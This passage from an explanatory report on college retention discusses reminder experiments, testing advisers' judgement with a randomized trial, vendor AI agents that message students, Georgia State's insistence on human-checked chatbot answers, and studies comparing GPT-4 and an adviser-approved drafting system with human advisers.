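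A college can't assume that its students will follow this pattern. Reminders are weak help, and they probably work best on people who are already close to acting. They also worked less well for students who had left the college by the time the messages went out. More intensive help could help a different group most. Athey and colleagues learned which rule was best only because their experiment had a large group that got no reminders, and most colleges have neither that many students nor a group left without help.

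The outcome was also filing by a deadline, not staying in college. An earlier experiment they cite, though, found that text messages about renewing aid raised retention into the second year by 14%. Automatic messages may work better when, as here, they concern a single task a student can finish in half an hour. But Agasisti and colleagues list a later attempt to scale up text reminders, this time about enrolling in college, that had no significant effect.

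### Can advisers tell who will benefit?

Advisers might be better at judging who will benefit from help than at predicting who will leave, because they can ask a student why she is thinking of leaving.

The research covered so far offers only indirect evidence that advisers use such knowledge well. Researchers could not tell from Georgia State's logs whether an adviser's actions helped the students who received them more than they would have helped other students. In the Colorado child-protection trial, teams with risk scores seemed to get better at choosing among children with similar scores, but they had a new report on every family.

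Advisers may not learn much about this from experience either. Many of the students who respond warmly to a call would probably have stayed anyway. An adviser who sees them stay may conclude that her calls work best on friendly, organised students, even though the calls made no difference to them.

A college could test its advisers' judgement. Before any outreach, each adviser would mark the flagged students she thought a call would help. The college would then choose at random which of the marked and which of the unmarked students to call. If advisers judge well, calls should prevent more departures among the marked students. Suppose calls lower the risk of leaving from 40% to 30% for marked students and from 80% to 78% for the rest. The trial would need about 960 students in each of its four groups, or roughly 3,800 flagged students, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between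 those two effects.

### Software that contacts students itself

Newer products do more than send a standard email. According to The EDU Ledger, SEAtS ONE and ibl.ai's MentorAI are marketed as having AI agents that message struggling students at any hour and steer them towards tutoring, a financial aid appointment or mental-health support. EAB says its assistant can start the next step by itself.

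Neither these vendors' descriptions of their products nor the customers quoted in the article provide evidence that more students stay. An administrator at Louisiana State University says EAB's assistant helps make emails more direct, and one at Southern Nazarene University praises its message templates. This help with writing is useful to a busy office, but it is different from letting software decide whom to contact.

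The German and Italian results may understate what such agents can do, because those universities sent standard emails, while an agent can answer a student's reply, follow up a week later and book an appointment. But the trials are a good reason to ask a vendor, before buying, for a randomized comparison of its agent with no contact, and preferably also with advisers.

Timothy Renick told The EDU Ledger that at Georgia State "AI never responds to alerts", and his reasons mainly concern control over what students are told. The university has a chatbot for routine questions, but people write and check all its answers. Renick would not support a system that wrote its own answers even about financial aid deadlines, and he is more strongly opposed to automatic answers about choosing a major or dropping a course. If a student mentions mental health, the chatbot doesn't reply, and the message goes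 to a person in the Dean of Students Office.

American law requires most college employees to report disclosures of sexual assault and some other safety concerns, but it is unclear whether that duty also applies to a chatbot or the company that built it. Sending such messages to a person largely avoids the question.

Renick's objections are strongest against software that composes its own messages. They apply much less to a fixed email written by staff, even if a risk score determines who gets it. Georgia State's trial found higher graduation rates under intensive advising, but it doesn't show that people respond to alerts better than software does, because no group in the trial got automatic outreach instead.

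### Language models compared with advisers

Researchers have begun to test language models on parts of an adviser's job other than retention. In *AI-Augmented Advising*, Lekan and Pardos (2025) asked 33 undeclared students at the University of California, Berkeley, about their interests, favourite courses and career plans. GPT-4 and 25 of the university's advisers then used the answers to recommend majors.

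The advisers agreed with GPT-4's recommendation 33% of the time. That is far more than chance, given 111 majors to choose from, but it is hard to tell how good it is without knowing how often two advisers would agree with each other. The advisers rated GPT-4's explanations 4.0 out of 5 for helpfulness and its answers to students' questions 3.8. Advisers who saw its recommendation before making their own agreed with it more often, which would be consistent with people's tendency to move towards a forecast they have seen, but the difference was not statistically significant.

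The advisers worked from a written questionnaire and never met the students, so they couldn't use what they would normally learn in conversation. They also criticised the model for not asking follow-up questions, through which an adviser gets much of her private information.

In *AdvisingWise*, Jiang, Haroon and colleagues (2025) studied a system that drafts answers to computer science graduate students' questions, such as whether a course counts towards a degree. The system can ask a student for missing details, and an adviser must approve or edit each draft before the student sees it. An expert gave high accuracy scores to 16 of the 19 answers they could assess, and the weaker ones were cases where the system declined to answer because it was uncertain. Eight advisers became more positive about the system after trying it.

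If such a system saves advisers time on routine questions, they could spend it calling students, but the study did not test whether they would. Both studies used models that are now well out of date, so newer ones may give better answers. Neither study asked a model to choose which students to contact or tracked whether students stayed enrolled.
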